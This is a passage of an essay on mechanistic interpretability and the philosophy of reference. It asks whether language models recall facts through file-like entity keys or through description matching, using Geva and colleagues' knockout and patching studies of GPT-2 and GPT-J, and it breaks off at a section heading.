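# How language models recall facts about a named subject: file retrieval or description matching

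## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that continues text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training on very large collections of text adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make those probabilities more accurate. Such a model can complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The prompt does not mention Apple, so the answer must come from the weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and splits such a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). Factual recall means producing the attribute when the prompt supplies only the subject and the relation.

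What does the model do with the name to reach the answer? The name might lead the computation to a store of information on one individual (a person, a company, a bridge), much as a reference number leads to a file. It might instead call up a bundle of properties, so that the model recalls facts about whatever best fits them. Either process would yield "Apple". The two would give different results in harder cases, such as when the stored facts are false or two people share a name.

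### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In an example from Geva and colleagues, the name "Pietro Mennea" is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point or a direction in a space of many dimensions. Paperno's *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (2026) gives a typical length of about 4,000 numbers.

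The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied and 28 in their other model, GPT-J. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its output to the vector already there. For one token at layer ℓ, with *a* for the output of the attention part and *m* for that of the MLP part:

*x*(ℓ) = *x*(ℓ−1) + *a*(ℓ) + *m*(ℓ)

Researchers call this running sum the token's residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to the layers above it unless a later addition cancels it.

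Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's residual stream. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the token's residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) illustrate this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head that gives high weight to adjectives brings information from "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", which makes "dart" a more likely continuation than "debate".

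The vector at each token cannot include information from later tokens. In "Beats Music", the vector at "Beats" cannot contain anything about "Music", so the model can first combine the whole name at the last subject token, which is the final token of the subject's name.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token's vector at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, applies a function that suppresses the weak ones, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each value in the larger set belongs to a neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that responds to a pattern in the residual stream and one that the neuron adds to the stream.

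This arrangement can store facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised neuron that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge and adds the directions for "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". They caution that an entity or property seldom corresponds to a single neuron, although the same arithmetic works for any direction in the space. The example leaves open what activates the bridge neuron, and the two accounts differ on this. It could be the name itself, or an accumulation of properties such as being orange, being a bridge and standing in California.

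After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, here "by", scores it against every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2 and GPT-J) and converts the scores into probabilities. If the prediction depends on information the model assembled at "Music", attention heads must have carried it to "by".

### Patching and knockout

To learn what these vectors do, researchers alter the computation and observe the effect on the output. Inspecting the vectors is not enough. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a simple classifier, called a probe, may detect a property in a vector even though nothing later in the computation depends on that property.

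Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "Instagram is owned by" with "Meta". A researcher runs the Beats Music prompt and saves the vector at the last subject token after the tenth layer. The researcher then runs the Instagram prompt and replaces the vector at "Instagram" after the same layer with the saved one. If "Apple" becomes more likely and "Meta" less likely, the saved vector contained information that later layers use to predict the owner.

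A patch can also change an answer merely by disturbing the network, so patching experiments need controls. In *Before the Word*, a study of how small models get from a description to a name, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared each patch with patches from the descriptions of other objects and with random vectors of matching size. Results also vary with how the researcher measures the change in output, so a single patching figure calls for some caution.

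Geva and colleagues use two forms of knockout, which removes part of the model's computation without transplanting anything. In attention knockout, they stop one position from drawing on another at chosen layers by setting the relevant score to minus infinity in every head, which makes the attention weight zero. When cutting "by" off from the subject sharply lowers the probability of "Apple", they infer that critical information passes directly between those positions at that depth. In sublayer knockout, they set the output of either the attention or the MLP sublayer to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, then examine what the resulting vector lacks.

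Geva and colleagues distinguish both from causal tracing, an earlier method by Meng and colleagues that perturbs the input tokens and looks for internal states that restore the original answer. Causal tracing shows where information is located, while attention knockout shows how it moves between tokens. Based on their experiments, Geva and colleagues propose that early MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at the last subject token (subject enrichment), and attention heads in later layers move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt (attribute extraction).

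### Two clerks and three questions

The contrast between files and descriptions comes from philosophy. *Mental Files in Psychology, Philosophy, and Linguistics* describes it as the difference between thoughts about a particular object and thoughts about whatever fits a certain description.

In the file retrieval account, a name works like a file number. The model uses it to find the subject's file, then outputs the entry for the relation in question, whether or not that entry is true. The file's contents don't affect which file the model selects.

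On the description matching account, a name acts like a list of traits (music, streaming, American, some tie to headphones). The clerk finds the record that best fits the list and reads out the line from that record. If enough of the traits change, the clerk ends up at a different record, even though the name on the slip is the same.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) use the file framework in *Making AI Intelligible* but call it deeply metaphorical and potentially misleading. The metaphor is useful here only if it corresponds to a difference inside the network. File retrieval requires an entity key, an internal state that stands for one individual and gives access to the stored facts, whatever those facts are. Description matching requires only that properties combine into a pattern, so we would expect graded errors in which the model mixes up the attributes of similar individuals.

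The picture of the clerk also combines three separate questions. One is how the model finds stored information, which is a question about mechanism, and patching and knockout provide direct evidence about it. Another is how representations are individuated, that is, when two internal states count as one representation and when they count as two. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, approach this question through ambiguity, where one name belongs to several entities, and variability, where one entity has several names. A model could retrieve files and still individuate badly, for example by keeping a single file for two people called Michael Jordan.

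Philosophers give two kinds of answer to the question of what makes a representation about one individual and not another. On a satisfactional view, a representation is about an object because the object has certain properties. On a relational view, it is about an object because it has a causal or informational link to that object, even if it describes the object wrongly.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a case showing that an account of how facts are found need not settle what they are about. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, according to which Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantive thing he believes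 about Peano is true only of Gödel.

Suppose a model learns about Peano from that sentence alone and works by description matching. The vector at "Peano" then amounts to "proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", which best fits Gödel. Even so, the word "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano if the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen find this membership plausible but do not claim to have established it. Suppose instead that the model retrieves a file on Peano that contains one false entry. The word again refers to Peano, on the same grounds, so the difference between the two mechanisms does not affect what the word refers to here.

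Mandelkern and Linzen are concerned with words, however, and the vectors behind words need separate treatment. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two conditions: an internal state must carry information about its object, and later processing must use that information in a way that suits the object. A correct theory must also allow for error, which philosophers usually account for by asking what function the state acquired in learning. If the vector at "Peano" led the model to produce Gödel's birthplace, the use condition would favor Gödel as the vector's object, while the history of the name would favor Peano. Evidence about lookup therefore helps determine what an internal state is about only when combined with a theory of content that specifies how to weigh these considerations.

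### Work close to the question

Philosophers have mostly debated whether the words in a model's output refer at all. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of words in the training text may be enough for reference, even if the system has never encountered the things the words stand for. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the argument for proper names. The causal theory that Saul Kripke made famous requires a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as others did. Koch holds that a language model's design takes the place of that intention, since engineers build models to continue existing usage. Others in Millière and Buckner's survey drop the requirement of an intention. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a term's history does not generally ground its reference, while *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of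 names connect to human chains of communication and looks to the intentions of designers. Little in this dispute depends on how a model looks up facts. Koch agrees in a later reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, which disowns any claim that models and people process words alike.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have examined related questions. Yona and colleagues ask whether a model builds up the meaning of an entity gradually over many layers or retrieves a compact representation through localized access points. This is close to the choice between description matching and file retrieval, but not the same, because a gradual process could end in a state that works as an entity key, and a localized neuron could respond to a cluster of properties. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) treats factual recall as a case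 of what it calls feature recall, in contrast to the familiar idea that networks combine simple features into complex ones. It also leaves open whether an individual's key or a description triggers the recall.

Two of the works already mentioned compare descriptions with what they pick out. Cárdenas Piepereit tests whether the state a model reaches from a description predicts the object's name, and explicitly makes no claim about meaning. Paperno asks whether a model selects an object before forming a description of it, or whether the object is just whatever fits the description it produces. Paperno's evidence concerns objects in a scene given to the model as an image or text, not facts it recalls from its weights.

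The nearest precedent is Cappelen and Dever's discussion of SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates the credit of a woman named Lucie. The network receives a long list of data about her, which they call C. On a descriptive reading, its output means that someone who satisfies C is a high risk. On the reading they favour, C works as a mental file, and the output is about Lucie because she is the dominant causal source of the information in it, even if some of that information is wrong. They conclude that nobody can discover everything about the content of such a system from its internal workings alone, because that content also depends on the aims of the people who interpret the system.

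SmartCredit, however, receives its information about Lucie as input rather than recalling it from a name. No published work seems to have applied both the file account and the description account to subject enrichment, so the comparison here is original. It has to rely on experiments designed for other purposes, and most of these experiments concern how a model finds facts.

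## What makes a store of information a file and not a description

An experiment can distinguish file retrieval from description matching only if each account rules out some possible results. Description matching is easier to state precisely, because philosophers of language worked it out in detail before many of them rejected it as an account of proper names.

### Fitting a description

In the version that goes back to Bertrand Russell, an ordinary name abbreviates a single description, and the name stands for whatever fits that description. Goodman, in *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*, illustrates descriptive thought with Barack Obama's birthplace. Write P for being the 44th President and B for being born in America. The thought that the 44th President was born in America then comes to:

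∃x [P(x) & ∀y (P(y) → x = y) & B(x)]

The formula means that something is P, nothing else is P, and that thing is B. Obama does not appear in it, so the thought is about him only because he happens to satisfy P.

One wrong detail is enough to ruin a single description. If a person's whole idea of Beats Music is "the American streaming service that a headphone maker launched in 2008", nothing fits, and the name would stand for nothing. John Searle's remedy, in a 1958 paper on proper names, was to tie a name to a loose cluster of descriptions, of which the bearer must fit a sufficient but unspecified number. Saul Kripke, who restated the view in order to attack it, let some properties carry more weight than others. Let Pᵢ(o) be 1 if an object o has property i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that property. Then:

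score(o) = w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o) + … + wₙPₙ(o)

The name stands for the object with the highest score. A threshold can be part of the rule too, so that a name refers to nothing if nothing fits well. The weights in this example are arbitrary:

| Property in the cluster | Weight | Beats Music | Pandora | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streams music | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has ties to a headphone maker | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
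| Is American | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Launched in 2014 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Someone who wrongly thinks that Beats Music launched in 2008, as Spotify did, still picks out Beats Music, which scores 9 points against 6 for Pandora and 5 for Spotify. But if the cluster contains three errors and reads "streams music, has no ties to a headphone maker, is European, launched in 2008", Spotify scores 10, Pandora 7 and Beats Music 4, so whatever this person says about "Beats Music" is about Spotify.

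Attention heads and neurons both compute weighted sums of this kind, so description matching is a natural hypothesis for a language model. It isn't the only one, because a network would use the same arithmetic to recognise an arbitrary code that stood for Beats Music without describing anything.

### Dossiers, cards and containers

In philosophy, the idea of a mental file was linked to descriptions from the start. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, a survey of the field, traces the idea to Paul Grice, who wrote about "dossiers" in 1969. For Grice, a person has a dossier for a description when it belongs to a set of descriptions that the person believes a single thing satisfies.

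In 1974, Peter Strawson illustrated the idea by picturing a person as a machine that holds one card for each cluster of knowledge about a particular thing. When the person hears that Caesar was bald, the machine withdraws Caesar's card, writes the new information on it and puts it back. When the person hears that Caesar loved Brutus, the machine withdraws both men's cards and adds to each an entry that refers to the other. When the person hears that two of the things on file are the same thing, the machine replaces their cards with a single card that has both names and all the information from the two, so the person learns something even though the number of cards falls. Strawson used this to explain how it can be informative to hear that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although both names stand for Venus.

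Recanati (2012) developed these pictures into a general theory in which files no longer depend on descriptions to determine which objects they are about. On this theory, a file stores information that a thinker gains through some relation to an object, such as seeing it, remembering it or knowing its name. That relation, rather than the information, determines which object the file is about, so the file is distinct from the information or misinformation in it. Recanati likens files to containers and holds that two distinct files can have exactly the same contents. For example, a person might know only that Cicero was a Roman orator and that Tully was a Roman orator, and never suspect that both names refer to the same man.

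Murez and Recanati (2016), in *Mental Files*, distinguish three components: the file itself, the relations that fix its reference, and the information it contains. In a language model, the file would be an entity key and its content would be the attributes that later layers can extract, both inside the network. The relation would lie outside the network, running through the training text in which people used the name.

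There is some evidence that people keep track of an individual separately from its description. Murez and Recanati describe the "tunnel effect" in vision. If a yellow ball passes behind a screen and a red cup comes out at the right moment and on the right path, viewers see one object that has changed. Path and timing count for more than colour or shape. They also report Sam Wilkinson's proposal that two delusions are faults in the management of files. Patients with Capgras syndrome insist that someone who looks exactly like a person they know is not that person, and patients with Fregoli syndrome recognise a person they know in someone who looks nothing like them. These findings are suggestive at best here. Goodman's survey cites a warning that nobody has adequately shown that the properties of visual object files extend to the files of thought, and a language model reading text has no moving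 object to follow, the nearest equivalent being a name that recurs.

### The marks of a file

For Goodman, a file is a cluster of predicates that a thinker takes to be true of one thing, and that the thinker stores and uses together. Her main illustration is domestic. Suppose that a woman's next-door neighbour also has an office across the hall from hers, and that she knows this. At work she learns that the person across the hall is a psychologist. At home she tells her family that the person next door is a psychologist. As a formal argument, this would need a further premise:

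1. The person across the hall is a psychologist.
2. The person next door is the person across the hall.
3. So the person next door is a psychologist.

If she keeps a single file on her neighbour, she does not need line 2. She adds "is a psychologist" to the file at the office, and it is still there when she thinks about him at home. Philosophers call this trading on identity, which means inferring from "a is F" and "a is G" that something is both F and G, without a premise that the two thoughts concern the same thing. The file also explains how a belief can last while the words for it change. When she tells her colleagues on Monday that the psychologist across the hall is funny, and her family on Wednesday that the guy next door is funny, she may be expressing the same belief.

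If she had not known that the man at the office and the man next door were the same person, she would have had two files. What she learned at the office would have stayed in the office file, and she would not have been able to infer anything from it about the man next door. Once she found out, she would have merged the files, and everything she had learned in either place would have been available in both.

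Kent Bach thought it implausible that a mind stores identities as beliefs instead of using files, because it would need too many such beliefs, one for each pair of things it knows about a person. Goodman's survey gives a deeper reason, inspired by John Campbell. If a thinker believes "a is F", "b is G" and "a is b", it follows that something is both F and G only if the "a" in the third belief stands for the same thing as the "a" in the first. The thinker has to presume that as well, and another belief stating it would have the same problem with its own terms. So the system must at some point treat two representations as being about one thing without stating that they are. Writers do this by repeating a word, which is usually enough but fails for a name like Michael Jordan, which belongs to more than one person.

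A file can also outlast its contents. John Perry gives the example of a teacher who keeps cards on new students. On the first day, one card says that the student in the first seat to the left has blonde hair, was born in Ottumwa and has on a red sweater. Later the teacher erases the seat, changes the sweater entry to say that the student once wore it, and uses what remains to recognise her the following week. It is still her card. Goodman allows that in an extreme case every entry might be replaced in this way, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. The file would then have lasted through the whole process, even though no single belief about the student had.

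A file can also contain falsehoods. If the neighbour turns out to be an accountant, the woman's file was always about him but contained a mistake. Goodman thinks it arguable, but not obviously true, that a file could be about someone even if nothing in it is true of that person.

A weighted cluster of properties can do some of what a file does. It can keep picking out the same object despite minor errors, as the Beats Music scores showed, and through gradual changes. But it cannot distinguish two entries with the same properties, and it picks out a different object when enough of the weight is on false properties.

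### Files that a description governs

A singular thought is a thought about an object that the thinker does not think of merely as whatever has certain properties. Recanati and Robin Jeshion, among others, hold that a thought is singular if and only if it employs a mental file. If they are right, finding a file would be enough to show non-descriptive reference. Goodman argues that they are wrong, because a description can govern a file.

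Her case is a fictional embroidery on the life of George de Mestral, the Swiss engineer who invented Velcro. Frustrated by his lack of success, de Mestral becomes obsessed with the inventor of the zip, about whom he knows nothing else. He decides that this man lives in the largest mansion in town and winters in the south of France. When a manufacturer turns him down, he concludes that the inventor of the zip has paid the manufacturer off. It is plausible that de Mestral keeps a file. He collects information about his rival over time, combines it without effort, and gets a good deal of it wrong. Yet the description "the inventor of the zip" does four jobs in this file:

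1. It determines whom the file is about, namely whoever invented the zip. If nobody did, the file is empty.
2. It limits the possible mistakes. De Mestral can be wrong about the mansion, but he cannot be wrong that his rival invented the zip.
3. It decides what gets in. He adds a predicate only when he has some reason to think that it goes with having invented the zip.
4. It sets the conditions under which the file lasts. He can give up the mansion for a garret, but if he gives up "the inventor of the zip" he has closed this file and opened another.

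Those who equate file use with singular thought can reply that the description fixes the referent and then plays no further role, much as a christening gives a child a name without becoming part of what the name means. Jeshion treats comparable cases this way. Goodman accepts that the reply would succeed if the description only fixed the referent, but her argument rests on its other three roles, which continue for as long as de Mestral keeps the file. She also grants that a less single-minded de Mestral might have started with the same description and ended up with a file that it did not govern.

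Murez and Recanati suggest a different answer. They accept that descriptive files exist, but propose that these are less basic in evolution than files that rest on a relation to an object, and that they presuppose such files. Elsewhere, Recanati conjectures that descriptive files only simulate reference. This may be true of people, but it is inconsistent with the claim that every thought using a file is singular in the full sense. It also has no obvious application to a network that learned everything it knows from text.

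Goodman's own account has difficulty with an example of Jeshion's. Jeshion's father planned a cake-delivery business and named it Dessert Sensations long before it existed. If the description "the cake-delivery business I will one day open" governs his file, the file would close when he decided to open a gelateria instead, even though most of his ideas about the business would carry over. That seems wrong, and it is hard to find another description that does better. Goodman therefore introduces holistically descriptive files, each governed jointly by a core cluster of descriptions. At any time, at least one description in the core must be true of the object, but any of them can later be dropped, so the whole core may eventually be new.

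This puts Searle's cluster of descriptions inside a file, and Goodman presents it as a preliminary suggestion. If one business fits one description in the core and a second business fits another, both meet the requirement that at least one description be true. A scoring rule that weights the descriptions would decide between them.

In a language model, an entity key and a description can therefore coexist. Even if researchers found such a key for Beats Music, the model might enter that state only when the text refers to something that meets a condition, such as being a headphone company's streaming service or just having the name "Beats Music". After showing that the file exists, researchers would still need to show what opens it.

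### Filing with and without files

In *Mental Filing*, Goodman and Gray question whether the theory needs files at all. They accept that minds file, in the sense that minds treat some pieces of information as being about the same thing and act accordingly, but they reject the idea of a container that holds the information. This idea raises awkward questions, such as whether the belief that Caesar loved Brutus belongs in the Caesar file, the Brutus file or both. And if the Caesar file contains beliefs about Caesar, and each of those beliefs has the file as a component, then the file and the beliefs contain each other.

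Goodman and Gray's main argument is a thought experiment. Smith has two files on Mark Twain, one under "Twain" and one under his real name, "Clemens", and does not know that they concern the same man. If the contents of the two files were swapped, Smith could justifiably draw the same conclusions as before, because the items would still be grouped in the same way. Goodman and Gray conclude that these inferences are explained entirely by a relation between representations, which they call coordination. They give two conditions for it. The thinker must be disposed to combine the two pieces of information when the occasion arises. There must also be some channel, such as watching a bird in flight, that could provide further information the thinker would combine with both. The second condition rules out a creature that sorts its information at random and would combine two facts about one bird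 only by luck.

Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, replies that a disposition needs a cause. If Lucy believes that Honey is a dog and hears that Honey hates going out in the rain, she concludes that at least one dog hates the rain. Something in her cognitive system must dispose her to draw this conclusion, and Clarke proposes calling it a file. A file consists of an object, an open-ended collection of categories, and an association between them that leads the system to answer "at least one" when asked how many things fall under all of those categories. Clarke argues that anyone who denies that such files exist must deny either that people have these dispositions or that the dispositions have a cause. This definition is very broad, because it allows the cause of the inference to be spread over the entire system.

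Tałasiewicz (2022), in *Files are mental particulars*, defends files on other grounds. Besides its contents, a file has what Tałasiewicz calls metadata: its type, when and how the thinker opened it, and its links to other files. An example from Peter Pagin shows why this might matter. A woman believes there are two moths in her kitchen and opens a file on each, but there is only one, which she keeps losing and finding again. Both files come from the same moth, and nothing in the outside world distinguishes them, yet she will not combine their contents. Tałasiewicz holds that the circumstances in which she opened the files keep them separate. Tałasiewicz also answers that Smith's demand about exchanged contents is unreasonable, since it makes no difference to physics which electron is which, and nobody denies for that reason that electrons exist.

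Goodman and Gray could answer that the woman is not disposed to combine what she has learned about "the two moths", which on their account is enough to make her representations uncoordinated. But this describes the separation without explaining it, and Tałasiewicz and Clarke both ask for an explanation.

The disagreement narrows in a later paper, *Mental Filing, Continued…*, where Goodman and Gray stress that they accept mental representations of objects and reject only the claim that these are structured like containers. They complain that Clarke sometimes seems to count any organisation that achieves filing as a file. They argue that if files with contents are real, some psychological process should be sensitive to that structure. For instance, a mind that stored "Caesar loved Brutus" once under each name might lose one copy through some intervention and keep the other. They say defenders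 of files have rarely looked for such effects.

These positions concern human minds, where such precise interventions are hard to make. Patching and knockout make them feasible in a language model. To test Clarke's position, one would look for a state that causes the model to combine facts. With that state knocked out, the model should still handle "is a dog" and "hates the rain" as categories, but no longer combine them for Honey. To test Tałasiewicz's, one would look for pairs of individuals about whom the model stores the same attributes. If later layers still treat the two differently, something other than the attributes must distinguish them.

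Goodman and Gray would accept representations scattered across the network, provided that what the model learns through one becomes available through the others. To convince them that there are containers, a researcher would have to find an effect like the lost copy. For example, the model might store the ownership of Beats Music once under Beats Music and again under Apple. Removing the first entry would then spoil its completion of "Beats Music is owned by" but leave its answers about Apple's purchases intact. An entity key gives access to facts but need not contain them, so doubts about containers don't apply to it.

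### Four tests

Researchers can test a language model for the features of a file, if each test includes a possible result that description matching would not also produce.

To find a key separate from the contents, a researcher needs a state at the last subject token that gives access to the stored facts about Beats Music but does not contain them. Copying only that key into a prompt about another company should change all the answers at once, including the owner, the founders and the launch date. Copying the whole vector would not be enough, because it would carry over the attributes along with any key. Removing one attribute, such as the tie to headphones, should leave access to the others intact. If the model matches descriptions instead, each attribute removed should make it somewhat more likely to answer about a different company. Subjects with nearly identical attributes give the clearest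 comparison, because the model should confuse them if it matches descriptions but not if it uses separate keys.

A test of error tolerance needs false entries that carry enough weight for another individual to fit the stored properties better, as Spotify did in the altered cluster. One false entry can't distinguish a file from a description, because a cluster can absorb it. If the name "Beats Music" still leads to the remaining facts about Beats Music, along with the false ones, that supports file retrieval, whereas if the model begins to supply Spotify's founders, that supports matching. The researcher also has to vary which entries are false, because a file like de Mestral's would withstand every error except one.

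A model's weights stay fixed while it answers a prompt, so testing whether a file survives changes to its contents requires further training or a direct edit to the weights. If it survives, the same internal state should still give access to the subject's facts after most of those facts have been replaced. Surviving gradual replacement is weak evidence, because a holistically descriptive file would survive it too. Replacing the core properties all at once is a stronger test, because a key that doesn't depend on those properties would still pick out the individual, while a cluster of descriptions would not.

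Goodman's neighbour illustrates one mark of a file, which is that information in it can be pooled without an identity premise, a statement that the facts concern the same subject. To test a model for this, a researcher could train it on one text in which an invented company is Norwegian and another in which the same company makes lifts, then ask for a Norwegian company that makes lifts. In a second version, the two texts would use different names, with nothing to indicate that both belong to one company. A model that keeps files should fail at first. After reading that the two names stand for the same company, it should pool everything it has stored under either name, including facts that the statement of identity did not mention. A model that matches descriptions would mix facts about similar companies whether or not they were identical. A correct answer alone does not show that the model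 did without the premise, since it might work out the identity in its middle layers. The researcher would have to look for that step and block it.

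## How the subject's representation is built and read

Tests like these require knowing where in the network the facts about a subject gather and which components draw on them. The standard picture comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and sampled only those the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Their results therefore describe successful recall. The sample leaves out cases where a model gets a fact wrong or confuses two subjects, which is where file retrieval and description matching would differ most.

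### Two deliveries to the last position

Geva and colleagues first used attention knockout to find when information reaches the position at which the model predicts the answer. They blocked attention from that position to either the subject or the relation across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), and repeated this at each depth of the network. Across all prompts, blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. So in "Beats Music is owned by", the final "by" receives the information that the question concerns ownership before it receives what it needs about Beats Music.

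Part of the 60% fall comes from blocking the first token of the prompt. GPT-style models depend heavily on that token whatever it is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When the researchers left the first position visible, the largest fall shrank to 40%, though the relation's information still arrived before the subject's. In GPT-2 they also blocked every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token ("Music" in this example) stayed visible, and typically lost between 50% and 100% of its probability if that token was hidden. Information may still have crossed between two positions below the blocked window, which is why the researchers blocked several layers at a time.

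### What gathers at the last subject token

To find out what a vector like the one at "Music" contains when "by" draws on it, Geva and colleagues treated such vectors as if they were the final layer's output and converted them into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are often recognisably related to the subject. For Iron Man, at layer 40 of GPT-2, they include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "comics", "suit", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, at layer 22 of GPT-J, they include "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "throws" and "retired". When a prompt opens with the name, these vectors cannot reflect the question, because it comes later.

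To measure this, the researchers defined an attributes rate. For each subject they searched Wikipedia, kept up to 100 paragraphs in which the subject's name appeared in the text or title, and split them into tokens. After they discarded common words and very short fragments, about 1,100 tokens per subject remained. If *A* is this set and *T* is the set of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a vector, then:

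attributes rate = (number of tokens in both *T* and *A*) / 50

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, so about 25 of the 50 tokens also occurred in the Wikipedia paragraphs. The rate was much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt. It was also lower before the first layer, when each token has only a fixed vector called its embedding. Taking the embedding with the highest rate for each subject gave an average of only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J.

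The attributes rate measures association, not truth. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist", which do not describe him. A model that filled in the traits of a typical South-East Asian statesman would be expected to make errors like these. But a file can also contain mistakes and loose associations, and converting a vector into vocabulary tokens only approximates what it encodes.

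The attributes come mainly from the early MLP layers. When the researchers knocked out ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. From the individual neurons that contributed strongly, they also picked out some interpretable ones by hand. For Beats Music, a neuron in layer 20 of GPT-2 raises the scores of "Apple", "iPod", "iOS", "cloud" and "software". For Mark Walters, an English footballer, a neuron in layer 10 raises "striker" and "midfielder" along with "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports.

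Neurons of this kind add topics that many subjects share, so the finished vector seems to be assembled from common parts. But the experiment does not show what activates these neurons. According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, an MLP layer can both combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the man and recall facts from that feature. The early layers might therefore be looking up an individual or matching a pattern.

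### Extraction, and contents held by the reader

Geva and colleagues suspected that attention carries the attribute itself from the subject ("Music") to the last position ("by"). They converted the update that each attention layer adds at the last position into token scores and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer, a match they call an extraction event. At least one attention layer produced an extraction event in 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. The MLP layers at the same position did so in only 31.3% and 41% of prompts. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention layers' rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation's tokens lowered it to 31.5%.

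Extraction also depends on enrichment. The researchers gave the later attention layers outdated vectors for the subject, taken from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 and 20. This cut the extraction rate by up to 50%. Outdated vectors for the relation reduced it less, so the model finishes processing the relation much earlier.

In an extraction event, the attribute ranks first in the attention update, but its average rank in the subject's vector, taken at the last subject token, was 999.5. That is within the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but far below "Marvel" or "quarterback" and well outside the 50 tokens used to compute the attributes rate. A few very poor ranks can distort an average, so the typical attribute may rank higher. Even so, something between the subject's vector and the update raises the answer above many competing tokens, so the attention heads don't simply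 pass on whatever is most prominent in that vector.

The vector may already encode that Apple owns Beats Music, in a form that does not show up as the token "Apple" until a head translates it. Or the head's own weights may supply the answer. Geva and colleagues found evidence of the latter. A head's value and output matrices combine into one fixed matrix, *W*, which determines what the head writes for anything it reads. With *E* for the matrix of token embeddings, they computed:

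*G* = *Eᵀ W E*

Each row of *G* lists how strongly the head would promote each output token after reading a given input token. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the correct attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and a few heads held hundreds of them. One head, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple" and "Macintosh". The calculation only approximates what the head does, because it uses raw embeddings, while a head in the running model reads enriched vectors.

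If the finding is right, some of what a model knows about a subject is not in the subject's vector. Suppose this vector, *x*, is the sum of an entity key *k* and several attributes, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Apart from some rescaling, a head's output is then:

*W x* = *W k* + *W a*₁ + *W a*₂ + …

"Apple" might come from *W a*₁, if *a*₁ already encodes the owner and the head only translates it. It might also come from *W k*, if the head's weights pair the key *k* with Apple. Nobody could tell which from the output alone.

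If the answer comes from *W k*, the file on Beats Music is an odd container, because some of its contents are stored in the components that read it. In terms of the clerk analogy, the slip would carry only a number, and each department would keep its own ledger under that number. The entries in different ledgers would form a single file because they share the number. An entity key can work this way, and the arrangement should suit Goodman and Gray, who reject containers. A supporter of description matching can also place contents in the head that reads the representation, provided that the head pairs its answers with traits rather than individuals. For example, a head that paired "Apple" with being a music service tied to a headphone maker would give the same answer for any company with those traits.

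Some of the mappings fit neither account well. One head maps "van", in the name of the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam" and "Dutch". Another maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "stadt" to "Germany". These heads would do the same for anyone with such a name, including a person called "van" something who had never been to the Netherlands. This could be called description matching if the description can be as general as "someone with a Dutch name", but a model that answers this way has not identified the subject. Its correct answers still count as recalled facts on CounterFact.

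### Adding up partial answers

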